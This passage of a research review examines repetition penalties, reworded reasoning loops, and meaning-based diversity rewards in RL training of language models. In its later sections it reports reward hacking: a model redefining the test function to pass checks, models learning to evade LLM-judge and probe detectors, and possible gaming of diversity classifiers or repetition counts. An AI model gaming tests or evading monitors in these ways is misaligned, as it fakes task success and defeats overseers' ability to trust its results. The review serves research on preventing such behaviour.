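Wang and colleagues' final recipe doesn't penalise gibberish either. A wrong answer made of random characters incurs no penalty and earns the same length reward as a real attempt of the same length. But it earns no more than that, and length beyond the target adds nothing, so these two terms don't push the model towards gibberish. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL term, which would have penalised random characters heavily because the starting model gives such text a very low probability. The collapse is therefore strong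 evidence against rewarding a raw count of distinct sequences, but much weaker evidence against penalising repeats.

In *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a competitor's training log, gibberish appeared after the author added a sampling penalty, but this is only an anecdote.

### Loops in new words

A reasoning model can also go in circles while its wording keeps changing, which is harder to recognise than gibberish. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that this tends to happen before a model starts repeating whole sentences exactly.

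To detect responses that repeat themselves, one study represented each sentence by the average of the model's final-layer activations, the numbers that layer computes for each token. It then sorted the sentences of a response into 200 clusters by similarity. If the sentences cycle regularly through the same clusters, the response is repeating itself, even if no sentence recurs.

One cluster, from a model with 14 billion parameters, contained these three sentences:

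- "Wait, let me think differently."
- "Wait, maybe I need to think about the equation differently."
- "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again."

They contain 23 word 3-grams when placed one after another, and only two of these are repeats. The repetition ratio is 0.09, so an n-gram penalty would have almost no effect on them.

The clusters group sentences only roughly by meaning. One cluster contains both "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which are similar in tone but express different ideas. With only 200 clusters, a response of 1,000 sentences must also return to an already used cluster at least 800 times. The evidence for circling is therefore that the returns form a regular cycle, which Duan and colleagues show in plots of individual responses from two models.

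A larger test supports the claim that something changes before exact repetition begins. The test used a classifier trained to distinguish activations in loops from those in normal reasoning, and raised an alarm when the classifier's scores stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, the alarm came before the exact loop in 64% to 76% of looping responses, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal responses.

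This detector would be a poor basis for a penalty because it raises so many false alarms. Suppose 5% of responses loop, and the detector flags 74% of these and 24% of the others. Among 1,000 responses, it would flag 37 that loop and 228 that don't.

The published rates cover only exact repetition of sentences or digits, so how common reworded loops are is unknown. Duan and colleagues measured these rates on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they designed to provoke loops. The problems include divisions to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. The table gives the share of responses with exact sentence loops at a temperature of 0.6.

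| Model | LoopBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 44.86% | 6.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 36.00% | 3.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.43% | 3.33% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.77% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 0.76% | 0% |

No model looped on more than two of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (6.67%). The high rates on LoopBench therefore show that unusually difficult tasks can provoke loops, not how often models loop in normal use. All the open models ran with a sampling penalty of 1.1, so a mild penalty does not prevent such loops. Because every setting included the penalty, the tests can't show whether it caused some models to reword their loops.

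Duan and colleagues studied finished models and did not train any with a repetition penalty. They found that reworded loops exist, but none of the studies described here shows that a penalty in the reward causes them. A penalty on exact copying could plausibly do so, because it lowers the reward for the last stage of a loop but not for the reworded repetition that comes before it.

The closest evidence comes from Lazaridis and colleagues, who edited the weights of Gemma models directly but did not use a reward. The largest model often replaced its loops with endless attempts to correct itself. Models can also keep repeating the same reasoning when there is no penalty, as in the dog-walker problem of Xin and colleagues, where the model kept setting up the same equation.

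### Measuring diversity by meaning

A measure based on meaning could detect repetition that n-gram counts miss. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds one into the reward to address a related problem. After reinforcement learning, a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question.

They trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two responses mean the same thing. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it:

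$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here n is the number of responses in the group, and d is 1 if the classifier judges two responses different and 0 otherwise. In a group of four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug". Each scores 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three jokes, while the remaining two score 1.

The reward multiplies this diversity score by a quality score from another model, so gibberish and other unusual but poor responses earn little. If the two scores were added, such responses could be rewarded for diversity regardless of quality. Li and colleagues also dropped the division by the group's standard deviation, because dividing by it amplifies noise in rewards that take many values.

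Two Llama models were trained on 10,000 requests from real users. The table compares the original models with versions trained for quality alone and versions trained for both quality and diversity. The two diversity measures come from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges the responses.

| Model and training | Distinct answers, by meaning | Distinct 4-grams | Win rate |
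|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| 8 billion, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| 8 billion, quality and diversity | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| 70 billion, original | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| 70 billion, quality only | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| 70 billion, quality and diversity | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

Training the smaller model for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by 61% but lowered the share of distinct 4-grams by only 1.1 points. In the larger model, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the share of distinct 4-grams rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. A developer who looked only at the 4-grams would have concluded that the larger model had become more varied.

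These figures are good evidence that n-gram diversity can be a poor guide to diversity of meaning. But they concern differences between separate responses, whereas a repetition penalty deals with repeats within one response. To use the same method within a response, a developer would have to split it into steps and compare every pair. A response with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, compared with 28 in a group of eight responses.

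A model could also learn to exploit the classifier. In one example, the larger model, after training, gave four answers about where to buy a leather wallet, and two of them named the same brand for different reasons. Li and colleagues consider these answers meaningfully distinct. That is reasonable for shopping advice, but in a mathematics problem, a model could easily appear diverse by giving new reasons for the same failed approach.

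### Penalties based on imperfect detectors

An n-gram count is an imperfect detector of harmful repetition. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, tests penalties that depend on an imperfect detector, though on programming problems rather than repetition. The model, Qwen3-4B, could earn the reward for a correct solution by redefining the function that ran the tests. It tried this in 0.09% of responses before training and exploited the loophole in about 79% after 200 training steps.

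The benchmark compares two ways of handling responses that a detector flags. One deducts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, and the other discards the response from the update. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced exploitation to about 0%, compared with 0.9% for discarding. Across all the detectors, exploitation rose above 20% in one run with the penalty and in four runs with discarding.

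The likely reason is that discarding a response does not make it less probable. In the runs that discarded flagged responses, the model kept writing its own test functions alongside correct solutions, and did so increasingly often. A penalty discourages the exploit and probably related habits too.

However, weaker detectors did more damage under penalties than under discarding. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with discarding scored about 2.3 points higher on coding problems without the loophole. A false alarm under a penalty counts against everything in a good response, whereas discarding only leaves that response unused.

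A developer could likewise discard responses that exceed a repetition limit instead of penalising them. Discarding would do less harm when the count often flags useful repetition, such as a correct JSON list, but would also suppress loops less. None of the repetition studies described above compares the two approaches.

The benchmark also contains hints of evasion. In runs where the model went on to exploit the loophole, the accuracy of the detector, a language model acting as judge, fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, responses became much longer, and the detector was less accurate on long responses. These observations are only suggestive because each setting had only three runs. A conference paper on the same work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds medical conversations in which sycophancy earns part of the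 reward, and also stresses how much results varied between runs.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setting ten times and found that models learn to evade detectors. They also found that strong penalties proportional to a detector's score can leave a model giving only wrong answers. They recommend discarding flagged responses when the detector is a probe that reads the model's activations.

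Another test of remedies, *Countdown-Code* (2026), supports fixed penalties. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these penalties kept reward hacking below 20% while performance on the real task continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But filtering the fine-tuning data beforehand kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. By analogy, this favours removing repetitive examples from the fine-tuning data, at least when the model learns the habit there.

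### When accuracy rises with the penalty

Yeo and colleagues found higher accuracy when they added a repetition penalty to a length reward, as did Wang, Yan and colleagues. Evasion alone can't explain these results, because replacing copied padding with reworded padding should leave accuracy about the same. Neither kind of padding helps to solve a problem.

A repetition penalty can raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning. A response that loops until it reaches the length limit has no final answer, so accuracy can rise because the penalty makes the model stop in time. Suppose 10% of responses loop until they reach the limit, and half of those would have been correct if they had ended earlier. Preventing the loops would then raise accuracy by 5 percentage points. That is a real benefit, but testing whether the reasoning also improved would require comparing the models trained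 with and without the penalty on problems where both finished their answers.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that their model used longer responses well. At test time, they allowed their models longer responses than the models had learned to write. Accuracy levelled off or fell for the models trained only for correctness, but kept rising for the model trained with the length reward and the penalty. Padding would not raise accuracy in this way, however it was worded.

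They also used Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, to map the reasoning in 40 AIME samples as graphs. With the two extra reward terms, the graphs' average depth rose from 13.8 to 14.75 steps and their average number of branches from 2.15 to 2.30. In a separate analysis, cases of backtracking rose from 103 to 121.

The graph results are less convincing than the test with more room. The increases in depth and width are only about 7%, come without margins of error, and depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a new branch. Longer responses can also contain more backtracking even if the model backtracks no more often per page.

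Combining the length reward with the penalty also raised average accuracy in mathematics from 68.2% to 70.2% in a version of Qwen3-4B that had already had further training, and from 22.6% to 25.6% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All these comparisons tested the length reward and the penalty together, so the penalty's own contribution is unclear.

A more decisive test would be to collect wrong answers of equal length from models trained with and without the penalty, and have readers count the different approaches in each answer without knowing which model wrote it. If the penalised model's answers contained more approaches, that would be evidence that it had stopped repeating itself. If they contained the same number in more varied wording, that would suggest it had learned to evade the count.
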